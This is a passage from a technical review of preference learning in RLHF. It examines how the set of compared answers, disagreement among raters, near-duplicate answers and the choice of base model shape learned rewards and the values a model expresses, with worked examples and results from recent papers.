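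Kim and colleagues mention AI feedback as a source of labels for the repeated rounds, because human labels are slow and expensive. They note that if the labels differ from people's preferences, training will converge to the labeller's preferences. A developer who uses an AI labeller to improve coverage therefore brings another model's tendencies into the labels.

### How varied model answers are

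Whether poor coverage matters depends on how different the missing answers are from the ones raters see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model writes only secular replies, no number of comparisons between them will show who wanted a religious one.

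To measure the gap, the researchers surveyed nationally representative samples of 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 people in all. They wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and each participant saw 20 of them. Every prompt came with four answers from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, one of which was the model's default. The researchers hand-picked the other three from answers the model had written to reflect different values, taking one from each end of a dimension of values and one balanced answer.

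Most prompts used one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress autonomy and tolerance.

The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely, 20 times each. A judge built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had agreed with the researchers' own labels 80 to 91 percent of the time, placed the answers on the two dimensions. People in every country spread across all four combinations of values, but almost all of the models' English answers combined secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41 percent of the human scores lay within the models' range. The pattern was similar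 but weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, while in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

The 41 percent figure excludes every case in which a participant chose Llama's default answer. Participants chose it 61 percent of the time in the United States and 35 percent in India, with the other countries in between. Random choice among the four answers would give 25 percent. Participants may have liked the default's values or just found it better written. When the researchers included those choices, the human scores shifted towards self-expression, but many people in each country still leaned towards survival values, and the balance between traditional and secular-rational values remained. The models therefore express a narrower range of values than the population holds, but 41 percent probably overstates the share of people they serve badly.

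A more direct measure of coverage is how often a set of four answers includes one with a given kind of values. Averaged across models, only 15 percent of sets of independently drawn answers included one with traditional values, and 30 percent included one with survival values. When the researchers asked a model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", these shares rose to 60 and 53 percent. They call this method negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

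Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the narrower sets limit what a model can learn from them. They took prompts from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people talked to 21 models, and built three comparison sets with four answers per prompt. Llama wrote each answer independently for the first set, the second used PRISM's original answers from the 21 models, and for the third Llama wrote all four answers together after being told to vary the values they expressed. GPT-4o acted as a judge with a fixed preference for one value, and the researchers trained models on its choices. The table shows how often, after supervised fine-tuning and DPO, the judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A result of 50 percent means training made no difference by this measure.

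| Value the judge preferred | One model, independent answers | Answers from 21 models | One model, told to vary values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

The varied answers helped even with secular-rational values, which the model's answers already tended to express. If all four answers to a prompt are equally secular, the judge must choose on other grounds, so the choice carries no information about secular values.

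This experiment comes close to isolating the effect of the comparison set, because the rater's preference, the prompts and the training method stayed the same and only the answers shown to the rater changed. It also shows that the model could write traditional answers but didn't by default, so D was rare but possible in these cases.

The results are limited evidence about people because GPT-4o made every choice and graded the outcome. The advantage was also not universal. When the researchers put ten preferred answers in the 8B model's prompt as examples instead of training it, survival values did better with answers from the 21 models, at 49 percent against 43. In the reinforcement learning runs, they set the KL penalty separately for each dataset, often higher for the independently drawn answers to stop the model from collapsing into refusals, so some of the difference in those runs may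 come from the penalty.

### Whether the two answers in a pair differ in values

A reward model learns little about a value from comparing two answers that both express it. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, looked for such missing contrasts while tracing when a model's values change during training. They used 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and the death penalty. At intervals during training, they had the model give five answers to each question, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o's classification 92 percent of the time.

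The researchers took two base models from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, and fine-tuned each on one of two sets of example replies. WildChat contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains replies from an earlier OpenAI model. Fine-tuning changed the models' stances quickly. On immigration, WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, nearly all of it within the first 9 percent of training. Alpaca barely changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15.

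The example replies had similar leanings. About 72 percent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 62 percent of a sample of those neutral examples were refusals. About 67 percent of the Alpaca examples were supportive. In this stage, models learned the stances of other models before raters had compared any answers.

Preference training on two standard datasets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, then changed less. Bhatia and colleagues tried DPO, a variant called SimPO that has no reference model, and PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that many RLHF projects use. They describe the changes as minimal, which fits most but not all of their figures. On UltraFeedback, no stance on abortion moved by more than 0.13, but support for climate action rose by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO.

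In most pairs in both datasets, the chosen and rejected answers took nearly the same stance and differed mainly in length, tone and writing style. UltraFeedback's answers come from several language models, but using more than one model did not give most pairs contrasting stances.

To find out whether the data or the algorithms were responsible, the researchers had a larger Qwen model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They trained once with the supporting answers marked as preferred and once with the opposing ones. DPO now had large effects on the smaller Llama model. It raised support on immigration by 0.53 or opposition by 0.46, depending on which answers were preferred, and the corresponding rises on abortion were 0.84 and 0.90. SimPO had weaker effects, raising support on immigration by 0.15. The lack of contrast in the standard datasets can therefore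 explain much of why DPO had little effect before.

PPO barely changed this model's stance on immigration, even with the new data. The researchers attribute this to the KL penalty, and a smaller β did allow larger changes. But in their appendix, when the opposing answers were preferred, PPO raised opposition to progressive economic and social policies by 0.06 in the Llama model trained on WildChat and by 0.54 in another starting model. Both runs used the same comparisons, so the difference is direct evidence that the starting model also affects the result, although the experiment does not separate the reference model's effect from the reward model's.

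Public preference datasets contain more contrasting pairs for some values than for others. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) searched six datasets, two of which together contain about 400,000 comparisons, for pairs in which one answer clearly followed a given value better than the other. They started with 66 values from the document that Anthropic uses to describe how its models should behave. They assembled 4,000 pairs for each of 49 values and dropped the other 17 for lack of data. Selecting pairs by contrast can make existing data more useful for many values, but someone would have to write new answers for those 17.

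### Ways to widen the comparison set

Taking answers from other models is the simplest remedy, because it changes neither the prompts nor the raters' task. In the PRISM experiment, it helped with traditional and survival values, but much less than instructing one model to vary its answers. The 21 models tended to leave out the same things. Similarity between models matters even more for ensembles, which a later section covers.

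Prompting the model for varied answers has worked best so far, and Zhang and colleagues used this method to collect the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. In the first turn of each conversation, raters saw Llama's default answer and three others it had written to represent diverse values. The model still determines which values those answers represent. In the earlier test, nearly half of the varied sets included no answer with survival values, even though the researchers already knew to look for them. A value the researchers had not thought of could be missing from every set without anyone noticing. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the choice of each token more random, did not reliably widen the range of values.

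Exploration bonuses raise the reward for answers that are rare or have uncertain scores, so that the model tries them and raters can judge them. The exact solution from the previous section implies that raising D from one in a million to about one in a hundred takes a bonus of roughly 9β over the other answers. But every equally rare text would get the same bonus, and most of those texts are nonsense, so raters could spend nearly all their time rejecting them. Kim and colleagues also observe that many exploration methods require training objectives too complex to be practical.

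They instead propose drawing half of each batch from the current model and half from a fixed distribution designed to cover all the relevant features. In their theory, two rounds are then enough, and the number of comparisons no longer depends on the starting model's coverage. This requires knowing the relevant features in advance and being able to produce answers that have them.

People can write answers that no model would. Before their main survey, Zhang and colleagues asked about 200 people in each country to judge sets of model answers, describe a better answer if none suited them, and write their own preferred replies to four further prompts. They used these replies to decide which values to vary in the survey. A small amount of human writing can reveal what is missing from model answers, and a model can then produce the many examples needed for training.

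Using human answers directly in comparisons costs more. If D is always the human-written answer in its pair, the reward model may also learn to give high scores for signs of human writing rather than for what makes D good.

Even a correct score cannot raise an answer that the reference model never gives, so developers would also have to include answers like D in the supervised fine-tuning that comes before preference training. Fine-tuning changed stances quickly in the experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, which suggests that this could work if the examples contain the missing answers and are not simply another model's defaults.

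## How the set of compared answers changes the learned reward

Unlimited comparisons are guaranteed to recover the true scores only if all raters share the same scores. When raters disagree, as they do over religious and secular replies to grief, the fitted scores can depend on how often the model writes each answer, even if raters see every answer and the number of comparisons is unlimited.

### What the fitted scores reproduce

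Write μ(y) for the share of answer y in the comparison set, and suppose developers draw the two answers in each pair independently from μ. Write p(x ≻ y) for the share of raters who choose x over y. With unlimited data, fitting the reward model means choosing the scores r that maximise

Σ μ(x) μ(y) p(x ≻ y) log σ(r(x) − r(y))

over all ordered pairs. At the maximum, a tiny change in any one score makes no difference. Differentiating with respect to r(x) and dividing by μ(x) gives, for every answer x,

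Σ_y μ(y) p(x ≻ y) = Σ_y μ(y) σ(r(x) − r(y))

The left side is x's actual win rate against a random answer from the comparison set, counting a comparison with itself as half a win. The right side is the win rate predicted from the fitted scores. This prediction is the same increasing function of r(x) for every answer, so an answer with a higher actual win rate must have a higher score. The reward model therefore ranks answers by how often they beat the language model's own answers.

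This is a weighted version of the Borda count from voting theory. The ordinary Borda count gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks below it. Here the candidates are answers, and each rival counts in proportion to how often the model writes it.

When raters share one score, the true scores satisfy the equation for any μ. When raters disagree, usually no set of scores fits every pair, and μ determines which pairs the reward model fits well.

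### Three answers and two groups of raters

Suppose 60 percent of raters rank X over Y over Z, and 40 percent rank Y over Z over X. X beats both Y and Z with 60 percent of the votes, and Y beats Z unanimously. The table shows the win rates for two comparison sets and the winner's lead in the fitted scores.

| Shares of X, Y and Z | Win rate of X | Win rate of Y | Win rate of Z | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
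| One third each | 0.567 | 0.633 | 0.300 | Y, by 0.31 |
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 0.555 | 0.505 | 0.230 | X, by 0.21 |

In the second row, X's win rate is 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.6 + 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.555. The winner changes between the two rows even though the raters and their preferences are the same in both.

Y's win rate minus X's is 0.5μ(Z) − 0.1, so Y comes first whenever Z makes up more than 20 percent of the comparison set. Z has this effect, even though no rater likes it best, because the 40 percent of raters who prefer Y to X rank Z between them, while the rest rank nothing between X and Y. The more often the model writes Z, the more comparisons Y wins and X loses among the 40 percent, which gives their preference for Y more weight.

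If each model also serves as its own reference and β is 0.1, the first model ends up giving Y about 95 percent of the time and the second gives X about 89 percent. Another round of data collection can reverse the first result, because the first model has almost stopped writing Z and a reward model fitted only to comparisons of its new answers scores X above Y.

Changing the mix of compared answers can reverse the order of two answers' scores only if raters disagree about which of the two is better and groups of raters rank a third kind of answer differently. If every rater prefers one answer to the other, no mix can reverse their order, because raters choose the preferred answer at least as often against any other answer. With only two kinds of answer, the majority's choice always scores higher.

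The shares can still matter when the ranking stays the same. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) points out that two rewards that rank answers in the same order lead to the same optimum without a KL penalty, but generally not with one. With the penalty, the optimum also depends on the size of the reward gaps between answers, and those gaps depend on μ too.

### Preferences that depend on hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved the unweighted version of the Borda result, assuming that developers draw pairs uniformly, that data is unlimited and that the reward model can give any answer any score. They call the source of the problem hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. This includes who the rater is, what the instructions asked for and momentary lapses of judgement.

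In their main example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly and harms a few a great deal. Mentioning the grant may be better for users on average, but a comparison records only which answer someone chose, not how much better it was for them.

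A better method of fitting the same comparisons can't fully solve this. Suppose the 60 percent in the three-answer example value X at 1, Y at 0.9 and Z at 0, and the 40 percent value Y at 1, Z at 0.5 and X at 0. Y's average value is then 0.94 and X's is 0.60. Now suppose the 60 percent value Y at only 0.2, while the 40 percent value Z at 0.9 and X at 0.8. Y's average falls to 0.52 and X's rises to 0.92. If raters always choose the answer they value more, both populations produce identical comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove in general that such comparisons cannot always identify the order of average values, so we can't treat one row of the table as correct and the other as a distortion of it.

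They also show that, under mild further conditions, the fitted scores rank answers by average value if raters' departures from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. The proof shows that an answer's chance of beating any given rival rises with its average value, so the result also holds for unequal shares. The condition fails for polarising answers such as X, which one group puts first and the other puts last.

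Another consequence is that raters can gain by misreporting their preferences. With equal shares, the 60 percent could claim to prefer Z to Y, which would lower Y's win rate from 0.633 to 0.433 and put X first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues studied hidden context in real data using Anthropic's comparisons, in which raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. A reward model trained on the combined data is not given the standard used for each pair. They tested reward models on pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained on the helpfulness data preferred the harmful response 52.4 percent of the time, one trained on the harmlessness data 3.7 percent, and one trained on both 25.1 percent.

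Their remedy makes the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer, so that a wide range can signal hidden context. In the best version, judging each answer by the low end of its range cut the figure from 25.1 to 13.4 percent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2 to 66.2 percent. The experiment shows that a single score can hide a conflict between standards, but it does not test the effect of μ because it did not vary how often each answer appeared.

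### Near-duplicate answers

Language models often write the same answer in slightly different words. Suppose a comparison set contains five texts that recommend X, five that recommend Y and one that recommends Z, all equally common. Z makes up 9 percent of the set, so X has the highest score. Adding two rewordings of the Z text raises Z's share to 23 percent and gives Y the highest score, even though the rewordings recommend nothing new.

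In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that adding a text almost identical to an existing one, which they call an approximate clone, can substantially change the scores produced by the standard fit. Their theory assumes that raters choose by their own Bradley–Terry scores and that similar texts have similar values. The result holds even with enough data to know the true win rate of every pair.

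Procaccia and colleagues propose weighting each text by how different it is from the others. Each text is a point in a space, and its weight is the fraction of the space closer to it than to any other text in the set. A near-duplicate, or approximate clone, then shares its neighbour's weight instead of adding to it. The reward fitted with these weights ranks answers by their weighted win rate, and they prove that it is robust to such clones.

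The researchers tried both methods on the prompt "Describe Paris". OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers and simulated three types of rater, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. With the original answers, the standard reward model scored answers about romance highest. After the researchers added near-duplicates, it scored answers about art highest. The weighted method gave each topic roughly the same score with and without the near-duplicates.

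Procaccia and colleagues built this case to illustrate the problem and say it does not show how common clones are in practice. The remedy also needs a measure of similarity, which in the experiment came from another OpenAI model that turned each text into a list of numbers. The weights therefore replace dependence on one model's writing habits with dependence on another model's measure of which texts are alike. The researchers got similar results when they changed the boundaries of the space, but that does not test a different measure of similarity.

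Near-duplicates cause a more severe problem when raters choose from more than two answers. The usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that adding an option never changes the ratio between the chances of choosing two others. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) illustrates why this is implausible for language. If people are equally likely to choose "dog" or "cat" as their favourite pet, adding "feline" should split the cat lovers' votes and leave "dog" at a half, but under IIA "dog" drops to a third if all three answers have equal scores.

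Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on choices among four answers, one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. A large majority of the simulated raters preferred GPT-4's more informative style, yet the reward model gave higher scores to GPT-3.5's answers. Vote splitting can cause this. If 70 percent of raters prefer GPT-4's style and divide evenly among its three answers, each gets about 23 percent of the votes, while the GPT-3.5 answer gets 30 percent. Breaking each choice into three pairs, with the chosen answer beating each rejected one, doesn't solve the problem, because for every 100 raters, GPT-4's answers win 70 pairs against GPT-3.5's and lose 90.

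Xu and colleagues think the flaw is not pronounced when the model learns from ordinary pairs of answers and is trained to maximize reward. It can still be severe with pairs if the model is meant to give answers in proportion to how often people choose them, which is also the aim of preference matching.

### Learning from pairs without a single score

One possible way to avoid this dependence on the compared answers is to stop scoring answers individually. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) train a network that takes two answers and predicts the probability that a random person prefers the first to the second. If 60 percent of people prefer answer X to answer Y, a perfect network with unlimited data predicts 60 percent, however often the model writes a third answer, Z. They contrast this with a reward model, whose scores depend on the distribution of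 answers in its training data.

Pairwise predictions alone don't determine what a model should say, because they can form a cycle. In one example, Y beats X, X beats Z and Z beats Y, each with two thirds of the vote. Munos and colleagues therefore look for a Nash equilibrium, a way of choosing answers that no other way beats on average. In this example, the equilibrium gives each answer a third of the time. A reward model would instead give the highest reward to whichever answer beats the one the model currently writes most. Retraining the model each round on fresh comparisons, without a penalty, could then move it around the cycle indefinitely.

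In the earlier example of 60 and 40 percent, the equilibrium is X because X beats each alternative. As long as the pairwise predictions are right, this result doesn't depend on μ, so changing the comparison set can't alter it. But the equilibrium doesn't show how strongly people prefer one answer to another, and there is still no data on pairs that raters never see. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that with limited data or an imperfect network, the predictions may depend on which answers appeared in training. They also suggest starting the network from a language model's own judgements, which would bring in another model's tendencies.

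Their practical method also brings back the reference model's influence through a KL penalty of strength τ. If X and Y are the only answers, the equilibrium odds of X over Y are the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(0.1/τ), where 0.1 is X's 60 percent vote minus one half. Suppose the preference model is perfect and τ = 0.1. If the reference model gives Y 75 percent of the time, the trained model still gives Y more often than X, at about 52 percent. If the reference model gives X 75 percent of the time, the trained model gives X about 89 percent of the time.

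Munos and colleagues tested their method on summarising text, and another language model preferred its best version to an RLHF baseline about 60 percent of the time. They say this comparison does not establish that their method is better, and it did not test sensitivity to the set of compared answers.

### How much usefulness RLHF can lose

When the winning answer changes, users could lose very little or a great deal. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this loss by distortion, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method delivers, in the worst case over all populations. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and prefers x to y with probability σ(s(u(x) − u(y))). A higher s means that people more reliably choose the answer they value more. At s = 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at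 0 picks the first 99 percent of the time.

If each user supplies one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below about s/2. At s = 5 this bound is 2.5, so even the best method may deliver only 40 percent of the achievable average. This loss occurs because σ flattens for large differences, so a choice by someone with a very strong preference counts for little more than a choice by someone with a moderate one.

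Nash learning meets this limit for any distribution of comparisons. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that, with a KL penalty, the benchmark is the best model that stays at least as close to the reference as the trained model does. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover good answers that would require moving further from the reference.

RLHF has weaker guarantees. Without a KL limit, its worst-case distortion is at least about s for large s, and at most about s²/4. With a limit, it can grow exponentially in s. Gölz and colleagues prove this with three answers:

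- An excellent answer that fills most of the comparison set but that the reference model almost never gives.
- A mediocre answer that most users like slightly.
- A niche answer that only a tiny minority values.

Nearly all comparisons involving the mediocre or niche answer are against the excellent one. Both usually lose, but the minority's votes give the niche answer slightly more wins and so a higher score than the mediocre one. The KL limit prevents training from making the excellent answer common, so training instead makes the niche answer more likely, although it is far worse on average than the mediocre one.

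This construction needs a comparison set very different from the reference model's answers. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) show that this mismatch causes the exponential loss. They analyse RLHF with clipped rewards, where extreme scores are cut off at a limit. In a representative range of penalty strengths, the distortion grows in proportion to s × B, up to logarithmic factors. Here B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability in the comparison set and its probability under the reference model. If the two distributions are the same, RLHF achieves the best possible distortion up to a constant factor.

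In a common form of RLHF, developers draw their comparisons from the fine-tuned model and then use the same model as the reference, which meets the condition at least in the first round. Because B is a logarithm, a moderate mismatch distorts the learned reward only moderately. For example, if an answer makes up 1 percent of the reference model's output and 25 percent of the comparison set, the ratio is 25 and its natural logarithm is 3.2.

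Many real datasets do not meet the condition. Some, like UltraFeedback, mix answers from several models, and later rounds of on-policy collection move away from a fixed reference. Asking a model for varied answers to improve coverage deliberately creates a mismatch. B can be very large for an answer that the reference model practically never gives. Fine-tuning the reference model on the varied answers first would reduce B.

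The result still depends on the model even when the distributions match exactly. In the three-answer example, they matched because each of the two models was its own reference, yet the models learned to prefer different answers. The theorem limits how much average utility a model can lose compared with the best model equally close to its reference. Two developers could both stay within that limit and end up with noticeably different models.

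A good average can also hide poor results for one group. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) examines whether Nash learning's guarantee can hold for several overlapping groups at once. It considers chatbots that can tell users apart through saved settings or memory. This information reveals some of the hidden context and allows different answers for different people.

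### Whether the model's own answers are the right yardstick

Someone might accept all of this and deny that it is a problem. People judge an answer against the alternatives they would otherwise get, and those alternatives come from the model. A strange text that no one would encounter should not affect the scores as much as an answer that thousands of people receive. On this view, the model's own answers are the right ones to average over, and the theorem by Oko and colleagues is a reason to think this averaging works well.

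But training changes which answers people encounter. In the example with equal shares, including Z gives Y a higher score than X, and then training removes Z almost completely. Users of the finished model in effect choose between X and Y, and 60 percent prefer X. If the right average is over the answers people will encounter, it has to use the finished model's answers, which themselves depend on the scores. Requiring that the finished model be preferred at least half the time over any alternative leads back to the Nash equilibrium, so this defence of RLHF supports a different method.

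A better defence of the Borda count is that rankings contain some information about how strong a preference is. Someone who ranks several answers between Y and X may care more about the difference than someone who ranks Y and X next to each other. But this is no reason to give Z more weight because a model repeats it. Procaccia and colleagues' weights fit this defence better, because they depend on how different an answer is from the others, not on how often it appears.

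It is still unclear how often the effect changes a deployed model. The theorems let each answer have its own score, while real reward models generalise across texts. The clearest demonstrations also use simulated raters. A direct test would keep the human raters and the set of answers fixed, vary only how often each answer appears, and check whether the reward model's ranking changes on questions people disagree about.

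## What the reward model inherits from its base model

Real reward models generalise across texts using features their base model learned in pretraining. Those features determine how raters' choices between some answers carry over to answers no rater has compared.

### How the base model decides between equally good fits

The part of a reward model that comes from the base model turns a prompt and an answer into a long list of numbers, called a representation. The new output layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

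r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y)

Here φ is the representation and w is the list of weights. Training adjusts both, but the base model's influence is easiest to calculate if φ stays fixed.

In the four-answer example, suppose that raters care only about how specific an answer is, and that the model's more specific answers are also longer. On simple scales, A, B and C have values of 0, 1 and 2 for both specificity and length. D, the best answer, which the model never gives, has specificity 3 and length 0. A reward model that scores only specificity, only length, or any weighted average of the two fits the comparisons among A, B and C exactly. Depending on the weights, D's score can be anything from 0 to 3.

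The base model's representation determines which of these rules the reward model learns. Suppose the base model encodes specificity in numbers s times as large as those for length. When one answer is one step better than another, their representations then differ by (s, 1). If the weights start at zero, every update moves them along that direction, and they settle at (s, 1)/(s² + 1). D's score is then 3s²/(s² + 1), which is 2.7 if s is 3, 1.5 if s is 1, and 0.3 if s is one third. One developer's reward model can therefore rank D first while another's scores it barely above A, even though both predict raters' choices among A, B and C equally well.

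D's score would change only with comparisons that separate the two features, such as a short, specific answer against a long, vague one. The calculation shows how an inherited difference can remain after a perfect fit, but not how large such differences are in practice, because real training also changes the representation.

Models that do equally well on a benchmark can still treat individual cases differently, which machine learning researchers call model multiplicity. These differences often come from something incidental, like the random seed. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* makes the stronger claim that reward models built on one family of base models differ in a consistent direction from those built on another.

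### Scoring every one-word answer

Brian Christian and colleagues introduced exhaustive token search in 2025. Because a model's vocabulary is finite, a reward model can score every token in it as the answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This finds the highest-scoring token with certainty, without sampling answers from a language model.

The ten leading reward models tested with the method were built from either Google's Gemma models or Llama models. The choice of base model accounted for 27 percent of the variance in how differently the reward models ranked tokens. One developer had trained a Gemma and a Llama reward model on the same preference data. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama version to variations of "Freedom".

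The 2026 paper measured this contrast with word lists that psychologists compiled and validated. One list covers agency, the pursuit of individual goals, with words such as "success" and "skills". The other covers communion, forming and keeping relationships, with words such as "friends" and "love". The researchers wrote 54 prompts with small variations in wording, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. Scoring each token takes a separate run of the model, so in this larger test they scored only nouns from the lists.

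When the question was about the best thing, Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma reward models did, and ranked communion words lower. The average differences were between 0.40 and 0.43 standard deviations. With normal distributions, a difference of 0.4 means that a random draw from the higher group is higher than one from the lower group about 61 percent of the time, so the tendency is consistent but the groups overlap a lot.

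When the question was about the worst thing, the pattern reversed, and Llama reward models ranked communion words higher than Gemma reward models did. This makes it unlikely that each family simply scores certain words highly whatever the question. The results were less clear for word lists covering five moral concerns. Gemma reward models ranked words about care higher than Llama reward models did as answers to "best" and lower as answers to "worst", but for each of authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher on both questions. Those three differences may have more to do with the words than with values.

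Communion words outnumbered agency words among the ten highest-scoring tokens in both families, but the gap was larger for Gemma. Gemma reward models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama reward models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

### Tracing the difference to pretraining

If reward models inherit this contrast, the language models they start from should show it too. The researchers compared the probabilities that a small Gemma model and a small Llama model assigned to 82 nouns from the lists. Llama ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher, and this again reversed for the worst thing. The difference appeared in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions, so Google's and Meta's own preference training cannot be its only source.

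To look beyond the word lists, the researchers inverted the exact solution of the RLHF objective to recover a reward from log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)). With Gemma as the reference model and Llama as the trained model, this gives the reward that would have turned Gemma into Llama.

The raw log ratio of the two models' probabilities gives too much weight to tokens that neither model would output. If Llama answers "Freedom" 60 percent of the time and Gemma 10 percent, the logarithm of the ratio is 1.8. For a meaningless token with probabilities of one in a billion and one in a trillion, it is 6.9. The researchers corrected for this by multiplying each logarithm by the token's average probability in the two models, which gives 0.63 for "Freedom" and practically zero for the meaningless token. As a check, they fine-tuned Gemma to answer with one of ten words about authority, and all ten ranked at the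 top of the measure when the test used the same prompt format as the training.

Among the 85,517 tokens that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B share, "Freedom" ranked first on the question about the greatest thing and "Love" second from last, ahead of only a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models. These models ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

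In the original sample, three of the four Gemma reward models had 27 billion parameters, while all six Llama ones had 3 or 8 billion, so the difference between families could have come from model size. The 21 pairings make that explanation less likely, but they do not show what in the pretraining data produced the difference or exactly how it passes into the reward scores.

### Training reward models on the same data

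In the most direct test, the researchers trained new reward models from the small instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models, using the same settings and comparisons so that only the base model differed. One dataset, Skywork, had about 77,000 comparisons. They also drew subsets of between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a larger collection called Unified Feedback.

On Skywork, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start of training. It narrowed until about a third of the way through, but never closed. Both models moved towards each other. The Gemma model's scores rose for words such as "choice" and fell for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama model's rose for "families" and "marriages" and fell for "accuracy" and "decision". Skywork's comparisons evidently contained some information about agency and communion, but not enough to overcome the initial difference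 between the models.

| Base models compared | Comparisons used in training | Gap in agency and communion after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 77,000 | Narrower than at the start, but still open |
| Llama and Gemma | About 100,000 or more | Mitigated, in the researchers' assessment |
| Qwen and either of the others | About 100,000 | Still open |
| Llama and Gemma, with extra regularisation | More than 630,000 | Still wide |

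The choice of dataset made little difference, but its size mattered. Each run went through its data twice, so larger datasets also meant more training steps. The extra steps alone probably don't explain the improvement, because the gap on Skywork stayed open through the last two thirds of training. A more likely reason is that larger datasets contain more pairs that separate the two values. Bhatia and colleagues found that the two responses in most pairs from two standard datasets barely differ in stance, which could be why so many pairs are needed.

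The results with a Qwen model, which the researchers describe as exploratory, give less reason to hope that data will solve the problem. The Qwen reward model favoured communion even more than the Gemma one, and on Skywork its distance from the other models didn't narrow and may have grown. A larger dataset might still close this gap.

The last row of the table compares two reward models from other developers. Their training method keeps the base model's original output layer and penalises changes that would damage its ability to write text. This could preserve the base model's tendencies, so the wide gap after 630,000 comparisons is not evidence that ordinary training would leave one. The researchers trained their own models by low-rank adaptation, which adds small trainable matrices to the network and leaves the original weights unchanged. Training all the weights might remove more of the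 base model's tendencies.

The strong claim looks doubtful for Llama and Gemma on this one measure, because roughly 100,000 comparisons were enough to close most of the gap. The researchers caution that base models could also differ in many other values, and that correcting all of these differences at once may take more data.

### What the one-word results can establish

Developers train reward models mainly on full replies, so a single word is an unusual input. The specificity example suggests that the base model's influence should be strongest on answers unlike the ones raters compared. The gap could therefore be large on one-word answers but small on the paragraphs that chatbots write.

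The researchers reply that the result held across all 54 prompts and that the 2025 paper found the same qualitative pattern in longer answers. That paper used search methods developed for jailbreaks to find high-scoring strings of several lengths, including two and nine tokens. The researchers call this preliminary evidence. Strings found this way may be as unlike ordinary replies as single words are. A stronger test would be to train chat models against the Llama and Gemma reward models and compare the chat models' answers to everyday questions, which the 2026 paper did not do.

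The main results also come from only two model families, Llama and Gemma, with Qwen added later. The researchers chose the first two because both are common on RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models. They call for a survey of more base models.

A gap between two reward models does not show which one is closer to human preferences. The raters might agree with the Llama model, the Gemma model, or neither. If more data brings two reward models closer together, both could still be wrong in the same way. The 2026 paper includes no human rankings of the words, so it measures how much the base model matters but not how far the reward models are from human preferences.

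### Comparing reward models with survey answers

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven older open reward models with people. The data included 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. Elle had each model score all the options for a question, converted the scores into percentages and measured how close these were to the percentages of people who chose each option, with 1 being a perfect match.

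How closely a reward model matched people depended mainly on the reward model and much less on the demographic group. On PRISM, the dataset of conversations with 21 models, the reward models' closeness to all respondents together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. But the order of groups from closest to furthest was largely similar across reward models. On the Pew questions, the average correlation between their rankings of 60 groups was 0.67, and they tended to match people from the American South and people with less formal education best.

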